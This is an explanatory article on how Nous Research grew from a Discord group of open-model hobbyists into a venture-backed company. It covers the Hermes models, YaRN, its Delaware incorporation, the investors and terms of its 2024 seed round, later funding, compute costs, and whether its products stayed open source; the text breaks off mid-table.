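# How Nous Research became a company: incorporation and the 2024 seed round

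## What was Nous Research before it took investment?

Nous Research is an American artificial intelligence company that publishes language models for anyone to download. In January 2024 it announced a $5.2 million seed round co-led by Distributed Global and OSS Capital, as VentureBeat later reported, citing the company's post on X. A seed round is a young company's first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, to outside investors. Less than a year before the announcement, two hobbyists had been using the name Nous Research for models they gave away.

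### What volunteers could do without a large budget

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and even a small model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text. At each point, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

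Anyone can get the text needed to pretrain a large model, since it is basically the internet, as Jeffrey Quesnelle, one of the founders of Nous Research, remarked in the interview *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025). Outsiders lack the hardware. Pretraining takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), usually in one data centre with very costly cabling between them. In Peng, Quesnelle and Midha's *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (2024), a podcast episode from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Quesnelle said that Nous could not make its own equivalent of Llama 4, then the expected next generation of Meta's models, because it did not have 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU.

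Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet good at doing what a user asks. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) contrasts base models with instruct-tuned ones, which respond to imperative statements and which most people now use. A base model becomes an instruct-tuned one through a form of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to change how a model behaves. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining because the fine-tuner starts from weights that somebody else has already paid for. The fine-tuner needs access to those weights, which a developer keeps to itself if it offers the model only as an online service. Releasing open weights means putting them online for download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

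Karan Malhotra, another founder, told the podcast Practical AI in February 2024 how much the group had depended on open models. He had started by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with open weights, on Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. OpenAI then kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself, and hobbyists turned to open substitutes such as GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. Malhotra said they were stuck with mediocre models for some time. Then, in February 2023, Meta released Llama. "We wouldn't be here without Meta," Malhotra said. The French company Mistral released its own open-weight model that September.

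### The first Hermes model

The volunteers had Llama but were short of computing power. Malhotra described people working on laptops or on a single gaming card, such as an Nvidia 3090 or 4090. They could not tune a model with 70 billion parameters, so they asked how to make one with about 7 billion useful compared with commercial systems many times its size.

Their answer was distillation, in which a large model writes the training examples for a small one. Malhotra compared it to an engineer teaching a beginner the essentials of fifteen years of study in a few lessons. A group at Stanford had used this method to make a model called Alpaca. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate tens of thousands of short exercises, each with an instruction, an input and an answer, and trained Llama on the result. Malhotra wanted to do the same using only GPT-4, which would cost more but should give better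 examples. A developer known on Twitter as Teknium was already building such a dataset. Malhotra was then working with Open Assistant, a project of the non-profit LAION, which let him use some of its GPUs for new models. He wrote to Teknium and proposed that they pool their data.

They first fine-tuned Vicuna, which was itself a fine-tuned Llama. Malhotra thought the result was okay. They then trained the base Llama model instead, and this became the first Hermes. They released it under the name Nous Research, which at that point was only a label for their collaboration. "Nous" comes from the Greek word for intellect. The repository history of Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13b* (2023) dates the upload to 3 June 2023.

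The model did well enough on standard tests that people accused the pair of training on the test questions. Malhotra recalls that they did not yet know what a benchmark was. He may also be misremembering the size of the dataset, which he put at 50,000 to 100,000 examples from GPT-4. The model card for Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b*, the version built on Meta's next release, lists more than 300,000 instructions and describes the dataset as identical to the first one. Perhaps the larger figure includes data from other sources.

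That second version came out on 21 July 2023, according to Nous Research's list of releases. Nous Research then released Obsidian, which handles images as well as text, in October; a large model in the Capybara series in November; and a version of Hermes built on Yi, a Chinese open-weight model, on 25 December. By then, Hermes had become largely Teknium's project. Malhotra said he had not worked on it since the first version.

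### YaRN and the Discord server

Quesnelle arrived by a different route, through software he was writing for "choose your own adventure" stories. The available models could not process enough of a story at once. The first Llama had a context length of 2,048 tokens, so it had not been trained on longer texts and stopped working properly when given one. The model tracks word order through position values attached to the tokens. Quesnelle found that he could halve these values after training, so that the tokens sat at positions 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on. Twice as many tokens then fitted into the range used in training, and the model could handle about 4,000 of them.

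Quesnelle posted the trick on a Reddit forum for people who run Llama at home. Bowen Peng, who had been working on a more advanced version of the same idea, contacted him, and they began to collaborate. When Quesnelle also wrote about it on Twitter, Teknium invited him to a private server on Discord, a group-chat service. He found about 30 people there, many of whom he knew by name from open-source AI.

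The collaboration led to YaRN, a method for extending the context length of existing models. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reported that the method needed ten times fewer training tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. One co-author was a researcher at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, so YaRN was not purely a Nous product. In November 2023 the group released a version of Mistral's model that used YaRN to extend its context to a nominal 128,000 tokens.

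Malhotra's account of YaRN suggests how Nous helped researchers before it was a company. The researchers had already been studying context length, he said, and joining Nous gave them a central place to work and some access to sponsored computing. One named sponsor, a firm called Redmond AI, supplied computing power for the Llama 2 version of Hermes. Neither Malhotra nor the model card specifies how much computing Redmond AI or Open Assistant gave, or what it would have cost.

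According to Malhotra, the server started because strangers kept asking to join what was then a two-person organisation. It grew from around 10 members to around 40. Some were teenagers who had not yet been to college, some had well-paid jobs at large technology firms and wanted a freer outlet, and at least one had already sold a company. Most knew each other only by username and profile picture. They divided the work into data synthesis, training, agents (tools that let models act on their own) and simulation, though simulation saw little activity at first.

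Nous Research was less open than its products. Newcomers could see perhaps two channels. Senior members decided who got a developer role and, later, access to particular projects, partly to protect unreleased research. Within those limits, people chose their own work. Malhotra said the group picked people whose ideas it believed in and then mostly checked on their progress.

### The founders

Four people usually appear as founders. In 2025, Wikipedia's article *Nous Research* listed Quesnelle as chief executive, Malhotra as head of behaviour and Teknium as head of post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. It gave no role for the fourth, Shivani Mitra, whom VentureBeat described as an investor and researcher. Peng, who became chief scientist, is not among the four. Teknium is a pseudonym, or at least began as one; the developer signed the Hermes 3 report as Ryan Teknium.

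"Founder" here seems to mean a founder of the company. In his account of the first Hermes, Malhotra mentions only himself and Teknium, and Quesnelle joined a server that already had some 30 members. Quesnelle must soon have taken a leading part in the main project, because the model card for the July 2023 Hermes lists him, under his username Emozilla, as joint leader of the fine-tuning with Teknium. If Malhotra is right that the server came after the first Hermes, this happened less than seven weeks after Quesnelle joined. It is much less clear when Mitra joined and what she did in the volunteer period. Neither Malhotra nor Quesnelle mentions her in his account of the origins.

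### Why the founding has two dates

The 2022 date comes from Malhotra, who described Nous in Schwartz's (2025) Fortune article, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, as a group of volunteers who came together that year after meeting on Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code) and Twitter. VentureBeat gives 2023, as do more recent reports such as The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* and Dina's (2026) *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses*. Wikipedia's editors reconcile the two dates by writing that Nous was founded informally in 2022 and formally in 2023.

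This may be right, but it fits badly with what Malhotra told Practical AI. He said that he and Teknium joined forces over data from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and took the name Nous Research for the work that followed. That would make the name no older than the spring of 2023. Llama and Mistral, the models Schwartz mentions the volunteers adapting, also date from 2023. A loose set of acquaintances could have existed in 2022, since Malhotra said that members had been active for years in other open-source groups, including the KoboldAI community, which formed around 2020 or 2021. The best reading is that some of the members met in 2022 and that the group had a name, a model and a server in 2023. This doesn't establish whether they also had a company by the end of 2023.

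### Incorporation

In a Practical AI episode released on 6 February 2024, Malhotra called Nous "very recently a company" and said it was a C corporation, the ordinary form of American business corporation. Venture investors generally prefer this form because it pays tax on its own profits and can issue different classes of shares to any number of holders. Nous Research's *WorldSim Terms of Service*, effective 18 April 2024, identifies the company as Nous Research, Inc., a Delaware corporation. A large share of venture-backed American companies incorporate in Delaware.

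The exact date of incorporation has not been found. Delaware's corporate register would list it, but no extract from the register, securities filing or dated statement by a founder has come to light. A company normally has to exist before it can sell shares, so January 2024 is a reasonable latest date. The phrase "very recently" suggests the months just before. A date in 2023 is therefore plausible, and Wikipedia's use of "formally" implies one, but the year is still an inference.

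Incorporation gave the group legal powers that a Discord server lacks. A server is not a legal person, so only its individual members can sign contracts or own computers, and they may be personally liable if something goes wrong. A corporation can employ people, rent GPUs, hold copyrights and bank accounts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its shareholders ordinarily risk only what they invested. A corporation can also sell stakes in itself, which a seed round requires.

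The WorldSim terms show that the corporation was using several of these powers by April 2024. WorldSim was an online service that Nous said was designed to work as a game. Customers entered a binding contract with the corporation, which could charge monthly or yearly fees in advance or sell nonrefundable credits. It also reserved its intellectual property rights and barred competitors from using the service without its written consent. By contrast, Nous had released the first Hermes as a free download under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work.

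Malhotra came closest to explaining why the founders wanted a company. He said Nous meant to earn revenue from tools and services that would make open models work better, "good enough that you may want to pay for that tool", and that the income would support the open-source work. He ruled out a closed version of Hermes, which Nous was best known for. Hermes had learned from GPT-4's output, and Malhotra said the group did not plan to profit from models made that way, out of respect for the terms that OpenAI and others set.

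Quesnelle has given a broader motive. In TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, a summary of a later interview, he calls Nous a "research collective turned company" that offers an alternative to closed models. In the 2025 interview he also recalled worrying, before Llama 3 was released in April 2024, that Meta might stop giving away its models. Everything the open-source community built depended on Meta and a few others releasing models that were expensive to make. The remedy was to learn to pretrain models independently. Quesnelle does not say that this is why Nous incorporated, and the timing makes the connection uncertain. But pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning and was hard to pursue on gaming cards and sponsors' GPUs.

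## Who invested the $5.2 million, and on what terms?

Nous Research had investors it could name by the second week of January 2024. VentureBeat took the amount and the names of the two co-leads from the company's post on X, so both depend on the company's own account. The post is decent evidence of who took part, since a firm wrongly named as an investor could object in public, but the company chose what else to disclose.

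The exact day of the round is slightly uncertain. CypherHunter, a database of crypto fundraising, dates it to 10 January. Smol AI's *Nous Research lands $5m for Open Source AI* (2024), an issue of a machine-written newsletter that summarises AI chat servers, is dated 9 January. But that issue also covers the opening of OpenAI's GPT Store, which happened on 10 January, so its date doesn't rule out the 10th. In the next issue, AINews' *All the best papers for AI Engineers* (2024), members of the Nous Discord server were already discussing the investment. The investors may have signed earlier, because startups often announce a round weeks or months after it closes.

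CypherHunter also gives the fullest list of angel investors: Balaji Srinivasan, Alex Atallah, Yonatan Ben Shimon, Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI, Thibaud Zamora, Chris Prucha of Notion, Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive AI, Gavin Uberti of Etched "and others". The names probably come from the same X post. *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, a Chinese report by 茄子 (2026), gives some support for two of the backers, OSS Capital and Srinivasan, citing the database Crunchbase.

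Another database page, StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Nous Research raising $20M in January 2024*, lists four other angels: Arash Ferdowsi, Hari Lakshmanan, Max Mullen and Jennifer Wolf. They could be among CypherHunter's "others", or they could have invested later. The page's names need confirmation because it also lists the January round as $20 million, while the company reported $5.2 million.

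### The co-leads

A lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a round and puts in one of the larger sums, and smaller investors then join on similar terms. Two firms from different parts of the venture business co-led Nous's round.

OSS Capital, which Joseph Jacks founded in 2018, invests in young companies built around open-source software. Jacks calls this commercial open source, meaning that the company could not exist without the free project at its core. The usual case for backing such companies is that free software spreads with little spending on sales, because developers can try it without asking anyone for a budget. Some come to rely on it at work, and their employers then pay for hosting, support or extra features. The business can work even if only a small share of users pays. Malhotra's plan to sell tools around free models follows the same logic.

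Nous was an unusual open-source company. Such companies typically control the project they give away, but Nous built Hermes on other firms' models. It did have an audience. VentureBeat reported that the earlier Hermes models had reached 33 million downloads by August 2024, though that count presumably includes many repeat and automated downloads.

Distributed Global specialises in cryptocurrency and blockchain companies, so its interest is harder to explain by what Nous was making in January 2024. The founders' backgrounds may help explain it. Quesnelle had been lead engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company, as 茄子 notes. Malhotra later told Schwartz that the founding team was "crypto native" but had hesitated to add a blockchain element until their research on distributed training gave them a use for one. Distributed Global may have been backing people from an industry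 it knew, or it may have expected a crypto product to follow.

Some of the angel investors also came from crypto. Srinivasan is a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and Atallah co-founded OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. At least three of the ten named investors had strong ties to crypto more than a year before Nous announced a plan to use a blockchain.

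### What the angels stood to gain

Several of the angels ran companies that could benefit from free models even if Nous never made a profit. Reports of the round don't quote any of them on why they invested, so this is an inference from what their companies sell.

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one becomes cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. Open weights are free to download, but running them takes expensive hardware. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at the common precision of two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least two, and most people would rather rent them than buy them.

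The release of Hermes 3 in August 2024 illustrates the business. Nous trained the model on machines rented from Lambda, a cloud-computing company, and gave the weights away. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 640 gigabytes on a typical server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Storing the weights at one byte each roughly halved this, so the model could run on a single server. Lambda offered free access for a limited time, VentureBeat reported, and directed users who wanted a dedicated copy to its own cloud. Lambda is not among the named seed investors, but Prakash's Together AI is in much the same business. It rents out GPUs and runs open models for paying customers.

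Atallah had a similar interest. In 2023 he had started OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through a single account and takes a fee. Such a service is more useful when it offers more models. Hermes Agent, the software agent that Nous released in 2026, ranked first on the platform on 9 May that year, at 271 billion tokens in a day, according to OpenRouter figures that 茄子 cites. Nobody could have counted on this in January 2024, but an investor in Atallah's position might have hoped for this kind of benefit.

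Masters of Scale, a business podcast, introduced Uberti as the founder of Etched, a company challenging Nvidia with chips that suit only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A new chip maker needs customers who can choose their own hardware. People who download a model's weights can run it on any machine with software that supports it, whereas the developer of a closed online model decides where it runs. Etched advertised its first chip, Sohu, as running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 500,000 tokens per second. It would have had difficulty offering customers the same demonstration with a closed model such as GPT-4.

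Chaudhary's Glaive AI made synthetic training data, which is mainly useful to people with a model they can fine-tune. The argument works less well for Prucha, since Notion sells note-taking and office software. Notion would gain from cheaper models, but so would almost any software company.

The angels may all have invested simply because they liked the team and hoped their shares would become valuable. They were investing as individuals, and Meta and Mistral were already giving away models at far greater expense, so one more small laboratory would barely have changed the demand for GPUs or chips. The complement argument is probably a better explanation of why these people knew and valued Nous than of why they expected a return. It also suggests they had little reason to press Nous to close its models.

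### Nous-Forge and the chips

Uberti's participation as an angel investor may also explain a strange claim about the purpose of the round. According to Smol AI's summary, the seed financing focused on a project called Nous-Forge, "aiming to embed transformer architecture into chips" for powerful servers that would support voice agents and models with trillions of parameters. Chipmaking is one of the most expensive businesses in technology, and $5.2 million would have been a small budget for entering it.

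The description fits Etched almost word for word. Takahashi's *Etched raises $120M in challenge to Nvidia in AI with transformer chips* reports Etched's claim that it is creating the world's most powerful servers for running transformers by burning the transformer architecture into its chips. Nous's own Forge was software. In August 2024, VentureBeat described the forthcoming Nous Forge as an open-source "orchestration platform", meaning software that coordinates models and other tools, and again credited the company's X account. Later that year, Nous Research launched a test version of the Forge Reasoning API, an interface through which other programs can send requests to a model. It drew on the company's work on inference-time methods, which try to improve a running model's answers without retraining it.

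The mistake probably arose because the newsletter summarised chat messages together with descriptions of the web pages they linked to. If the announcement or the discussion around it linked to Etched because Uberti had invested, the software could easily have merged Etched's description of itself with the news about Nous. The claim that the money was meant for Nous-Forge comes from the same summary. This is plausible, because Nous was developing a product with that name, but the wording of the post is needed to confirm that it was the stated purpose of the round.

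### The undisclosed terms

None of the three sources, VentureBeat, Schwartz and CypherHunter, gives a valuation for the seed round, so they don't show how much of the company the founders sold. Seed investors often get between 10% and 25% of a company. At $5.2 million, a 10% stake would value Nous at $52 million after the investment, and a 25% stake would value it at $20.8 million.

The reports also leave out what the investors received. The investors may have bought shares at a fixed price or signed a SAFE, a common startup contract in which the investor pays now and receives shares at the next priced round, often with a cap on the price. Buyers of preferred shares usually get voting rights and may negotiate a board seat, while a SAFE holder ordinarily has no vote until the SAFE converts to shares. The reports do not mention a board seat for either co-lead.

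One of the round's co-leads was a crypto firm, and crypto investors often ask for a token warrant, a right to a portion of any tokens that the company later issues. If a company builds a blockchain network, much of the value may end up in the network's tokens, leaving the shares worth less than investors had hoped. It is unclear whether the seed investors in Nous got a warrant. When Paradigm, another crypto investor, led the company's $50 million Series A in April 2025, Schwartz's anonymous source put the token valuation at $1 billion. A token valuation can differ widely from the value of a company's shares, and Schwartz does not explain how the investors arrived at this one, so it cannot be used to calculate the 2024 share price. Malhotra said at the time that Nous had not yet decided whether to reward users with a token of its own.

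Companies in this field sometimes disclose more. Pluralis Research, another startup that wants to train models across distributed computers, announced $7.6 million of early funding in March 2025. Srinivasan was again among the backers, and Fortune (2025) reported that the raise was for equity.

A public filing could answer some of these questions. American startups commonly sell shares under an exemption called Regulation D, which requires them to file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the year and state of incorporation, the directors and executive officers, the type of security and the amount sold, but not the valuation. If Nous filed one for this round, it should show whether the company was incorporated in 2023. Some startups rely on a different exemption and file nothing, so a missing form would not show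 that anything was irregular.

### From $5.2 million to $70 million

Schwartz wrote in April 2025 that Nous had previously raised around $20 million in seed rounds. Subtracting the announced $5.2 million leaves about $14.8 million from one or more later seed rounds. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) gives the same total but credits Fortune, so it is not independent confirmation. According to 茄子, Nous raised the $20 million between 2024 and early 2025.

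Schwartz names three backers, Distributed Global, North Island Ventures and Delphi Ventures, all of which invest in crypto. SiliconANGLE instead lists Delphi Digital, the research firm from which Delphi Ventures grew. North Island and Delphi are missing from CypherHunter's list for January 2024, which suggests that they joined later in the seed funding. If so, the later seed money came more heavily from crypto investors.

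Other sources give the total raised by 2025 as $65 million or $70 million. StartupIntros has $70 million, and 茄子 gives a range from $65 million to $70 million. The startup directory startups.gallery lists a single $65 million "Seed" round dated 29 April 2025, four days after the news of the Series A. Adding the Series A to different parts of the seed money gives these sums:

| What is added to the $50 million Series A | Total |
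|---|---|
| The announced seed round only ($5.2 million) | $55.2 million |
| The later seed money only (about $14.8 million) | about $64.8 million |
| All the seed money (about $20 million) | about $70 million |

The $70 million total matches Schwartz's figures exactly. The $65 million total closely matches the Series A plus the later seed money, so someone may have left out the January 2024 round or counted it separately. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because "around $20 million" is a rounded number. The seed rounds might instead have totalled $15 million including the first $5.2 million, in which case $65 million would be the full total and the later seed money only about $9.8 million. The startups.gallery entry does not break down its $65 million. 茄子 gives a range of $65 million to $70 million, but the listed parts (about $20 million of seed money and $50 million in April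 2025) add up to $70 million and don't explain the lower figure. Schwartz's account deserves more weight because he interviewed Malhotra and confirmed the size of the Series A with Paradigm.

StartupIntros lists a $20 million round in January 2024, which is probably all of the seed money recorded under the date of the first instalment. It dates the announcement to 1 January, a public holiday and a common placeholder when a database has only the month. The $5.2 million raised that month was about a quarter of the seed money if Nous's total funding is $70 million, and may have been about a third if the total is $65 million.

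## What did the money pay for?

As a private company, Nous Research does not have to publish accounts. The best evidence of its spending comes from job titles, technical reports and product launches.

### From volunteers to staff

Quesnelle and Teknium are the clearest cases of volunteers who moved to the company. The Hermes 3 report, published in August 2024, lists company email addresses for both of them and for its third author, Chen Guang. The addresses don't prove that the three were on salary, and it is unclear when any of them began to draw one. Malhotra was speaking for the company by February 2024 and still was in April 2025.

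Schwartz reported that Nous had a "20-odd-person team" by then. The Discord server had grown to around 40 members while Nous was still a volunteer group, so most of those members probably never joined the payroll, and some of the staff may have come from elsewhere. The latest figure, from the job board Simplify in August 2026, is 11 to 50 people, which is too wide a range to show whether the company had grown.

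Nous Research was trying to grow. Its *Office Manager New York City*, a job advertisement from 2026, describes the post as the company's first dedicated office manager, supporting a growing New York office and an "otherwise remote team". In December 2026 the company listed 11 open positions and promised "good wages, long months of complete focus, constant danger". The line parodies a recruitment notice, often attributed to the explorer Ernest Shackleton, that offered small wages.

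Nous Research now spends some of its money on software work done by AI. According to the company's *Nous Blog*, Hermes Agent reorganised its own code in about nineteen hours of activity, using 1,393 subagents (copies of the agent that each do part of a job). The company spent roughly $19,300 on models and estimated that doing the work by hand would have cost between $150,000 and $1.8 million. Such a wide range suggests the estimate is a rough guess.

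The leadership changed too. Quesnelle was chief executive in 2025, according to Wikipedia, but by 7 October 2026 Dillon Rolnick, who is not one of the four founders, held the post. Rolnick was still chief operating officer on 4 March 2026, when TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026) summarised an interview about the new product, so the handover happened between then and October. It may have come before mid-July, because 茄子 was by then calling Quesnelle chief technology officer. The reason for the change is not public.

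### What $5.2 million could buy in computing

Computing power is easier to price than staff. It is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. In July 2024 Lambda began renting out groups of linked H100s, called 1-Click Clusters, at $4.49 per GPU-hour. This rate is suitable for an example because Nous trained Hermes 3 on the same service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hermes 3, a super-creative version of open-source Llama 3.1 AI model* (2024).

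The main fine-tuning run for Hermes 3 405B, the largest version, took 2,086 GPU-hours on 128 H100s, according to Teknium and colleagues. That is a little over 16 hours of actual time, or about $9,400 at Lambda's rate. Nous started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta 30.84 million GPU-hours to pretrain, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card. At the same rate, that pretraining would have cost about $138 million.

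| Work | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $4.49 an hour | Compared with the $5.2 million round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Hermes 3 405B | 2,086 | about $9,400 | 0.18% |
| Fine-tuning all three sizes of Hermes 3 | 2,881 | about $12,900 | 0.25% |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | about $6.6 million | 1.3 times |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | about $138 million | 27 times |

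The seed round would have paid for about 555 runs like the one for Hermes 3 405B, but not for pretraining even the smallest Llama 3.1 model. Most of the difference in cost comes from the amount of text. Nous trained Hermes 3 on four passes through a dataset of about 390 million tokens, while Meta's pretraining data had about 15 trillion.

The project needed more than $9,400. Lambda's minimum rental was one week, or two according to ITOps Times, and a week of 128 GPUs costs about $97,000 at the list price. Before the final run, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model to completion at several learning rates (the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights) to find the best one. They also worked out that the 405B model needed at least seven servers of eight GPUs each to fit in memory.

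Lambda's *Unveiling Hermes 3* describes a cluster of eight such servers, used over "just a few short weeks". Teknium and colleagues report 16 servers for the final run, so perhaps Nous did most of the work on eight and doubled the number at the end. Lambda announced the service on 25 July 2024, according to AIwire's *Lambda Introduces Self-Serve Multi-Node GPU Clusters with NVIDIA H100 GPUs* (2024), and Nous released Hermes 3 on 15 August. Using 16 servers for the three weeks between those dates would have cost about $290,000, less than 6% of the round. The actual cost was probably lower, unless Nous had access before the public launch.

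Nous may have paid much less. Lambda called Nous a partner and used the model to advertise its cloud, and such arrangements often include discounted or free computing. Quesnelle praised how easy the cluster was to rent, but neither company disclosed what Nous paid.

Meta ran the training on its own hardware, so the $138 million is not what Meta paid either. A customer could not in practice have bought the same training from this Lambda service, because its largest cluster had 512 GPUs and would have needed almost seven years.

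Salaries were probably a bigger expense than fine-tuning. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per employee per year, including taxes and benefits, $5.2 million would employ ten people for about two and a half years. Halving or doubling the assumed cost would not change the comparison much. 茄子 writes that the roughly $20 million of seed money went mainly to developing the Hermes models and building the team and infrastructure. That is plausible, but the article gives no source or breakdown, and the claim covers all the seed money rather than the January 2024 round alone.

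### Products with a price

Nous could charge for WorldSim from April 2024. Its later products came closer to Malhotra's plan of selling tools and services around free models.

In November 2024 the company launched a test version of its Forge Reasoning API for developers, along with Nous Chat, a website where people could talk to Hermes without installing it. Nous Research's release list dates Nous Chat to 8 November. The company still listed Forge as a product in August 2026.

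About four months later, Nous opened a more conventional service, an inference API that let developers use ordinary versions of its models without running them themselves. Customers signed up through a website called Nous Portal, which now also handles billing and hosted agents. The portal had launched by 12 March 2025, when the announcement thread on the company's forum was last active. VentureBeat reported that it began with two models, a waiting list and $5 of free credit for each new account. The API used the same format as OpenAI's, so developers could switch to it without rewriting much of their software.

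VentureBeat interpreted this as charging for infrastructure and convenience while the models stayed free. But any other cloud company can also download Hermes and sell access to it, which limits what Nous can charge. VentureBeat named Together AI among the established competitors, so Nous was entering the same market as a company whose founder, Prakash, had invested in Nous's seed round.

Hermes Agent gave Nous something else to sell. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, so the cost of each call matters more than in a chat. Rolnick's pitch in March 2026 was mostly about this cost. He said users found Anthropic's Claude extraordinarily capable but might pay "a couple bucks" a day, not $100. Nous could also learn from what people asked the agent to do and fine-tune open models for those tasks.

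At that point Nous still had no firm plan for making money. Rolnick called the agent a gift to the community, and Nous held a hackathon partly to find out what the agent was good for. When asked what a new user should try, Rolnick suggested whichever task took up most of their time and they least wanted to do. TBPN Digest considered this a direction rather than a compelling use.

By July 2026 Nous was selling a hosted version for $20 to $200 a month, The Block reported. Users can still run the agent on their own computer or a rented server, so subscribers mainly pay Nous to keep it running. In October the company announced Hermes for Businesses, which is meant to let firms choose models by price and purpose while keeping their use of AI private. The job listings from December mention two versions, one that Nous manages and one that the customer controls.

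None of the reports on the 2026 fundraising gives a revenue figure. Nous said that people had cloned (copied) Hermes Agent's code more than 24 million times by October 2026, and it estimated that the agent accounted for about 2.5% of all tokens used worldwide, Dina reported. Neither figure shows how many people pay Nous. One person or automated system can clone the code many times, and someone who runs the agent with another company's model may pay that company rather than Nous. For scale, Nous would need about 21,700 subscribers on the $20 plan to take in $5.2 million a year, before the cost of serving them.

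### The Series A and Series B

Paradigm supplied almost all of the $50 million Series A in April 2025. Schwartz reported that much of the money would go to computing power and some to expanding research. At Lambda's 2024 rate, $50 million would buy about 11 million GPU-hours, 36% of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

Nous hoped to close the gap by training models on other people's spare computing capacity, spread across many places. It planned to coordinate the work through the Solana blockchain and reward contributors. Malhotra told Schwartz that people would see lending a GPU "less as a donation but more as a transaction" if they were paid. The system would start with participants who had access to data centres, although the method also worked on consumer GPUs.

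The next round was mainly for Hermes Agent. In July 2026 The Block, citing TechCrunch, reported that Nous was finalising a round of at least $75 million, led by Robot Ventures. In October Nous announced $90 million, which was to go into Hermes for Businesses. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Union Square Ventures, Y Combinator and Menlo Ventures. Simplify lists the company as Series B.

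The Wall Street Journal put the company's value at $1.5 billion in that round, though Nous gave no figure. That is 50% more than the $1 billion reported for the Series A eighteen months earlier, but the two figures probably measure different things. The Block describes the 2025 figure as the value of a token that Nous had not yet launched, whereas the 2026 reports refer to the value of the company, which normally means its shares.

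Suppose a startup plans to issue a billion tokens and an investor agrees to pay $1 for each. The token valuation is then $1 billion, even though no tokens exist yet. If the startup plans to keep 200 million tokens and distribute the rest to users, staff and investors, its holding is worth $200 million at that price. Its shares would be worth that holding plus the rest of the business. The total could be much less than $1 billion, or more if the other products were very successful. Nous's planned token supply and the company's share of it are not public, so the 2025 figure can't be converted into a share valuation. Nous may have become more valuable between the two rounds, but these numbers don't show by how much.

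### How far the seed money can be traced

Hermes 3 is the work the seed round is most likely to have paid for. Nous started building its dataset in March 2024, two months after announcing the investment, and finished the model in August, well before the Series A. At least two of the three authors had come from the volunteer group, and all three were using company addresses. Nous could have afforded the computing on a $5.2 million budget.

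However, the volunteers had also released models every month or two in 2023 with sponsored computing, and Lambda might have sponsored Hermes 3 even without the investment. Most plausibly, the money gave people more time to work, since with salaries they could spend months on data and experiments. The dates of the later seed money are uncertain, so some of it may also have arrived before August 2024.

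The seed money may have mattered more through DisTrO, the company's method for training models across distant computers. Nous published a preliminary report on it on 26 August 2024, and the research led to the system that Paradigm backed the following year. If the seed round supported the researchers during that work, it helped Nous raise almost ten times as much. The dates make this plausible, but Nous has not said how it divided the money between DisTrO and Hermes.

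Hermes Agent is much harder to connect to the seed round. It came out two years later, after Nous had received another $50 million. The seed round's $5.2 million is about 3% of the roughly $160 million Nous had raised by October 2026. The early money helped the company last long enough to build the agent, but the Series A probably paid for most of the work.

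## Did venture funding fit the open-source mission?

On an earlier version of its website, Nous Research committed to "creating and proliferating open source language models" and to supporting "their unrestricted availability and use". By late 2026, it described its mission as to "create and proliferate open access to intelligence". The newer wording is easier for a business to satisfy, because a cheap subscription to a closed service could count as open access but would not be an open-source model.

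### What Nous released after the seed round

People who have only a model's weights can run and modify it, but they can't check what it learned from or repeat the training.

Nous Research released new Hermes models on 15 January 2024, within a week of announcing the round. By 1 February, Teknium had published OpenHermes 2.5, the full fine-tuning dataset for a series of Hermes models. Willison (2024), a programmer who reviews language models on a blog, described it as a two-gigabyte file of over a million examples, with a card listing their sources.

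Nous was slower to release the dataset for Hermes 3. It published the weights and a technical report in August 2024, but dates the dataset's release to 11 July 2025, almost eleven months later.

Nous published more of its tools with Hermes 4 in August 2025. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) links to the modified training code, the environments that checked the model's practice answers, and every answer the model gave in the evaluations. It describes a dataset of about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, which includes much of the Hermes 3 data. Based on the token counts in the Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 reports, that older, public data makes up at most about 2% of the total. The rest does not appear to have been released, and the report's page on Hugging Face, where Nous publishes its models, lists no linked dataset.

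Forge is the clearest exception to the open-source mission. Before the launch, VentureBeat described it as an open-source platform, but Nous launched it as an online service. Nous Research's product list links to the model weights and to Hermes Agent's code but describes Forge only as an API.

| Release | Weights | Data | Code | Method | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
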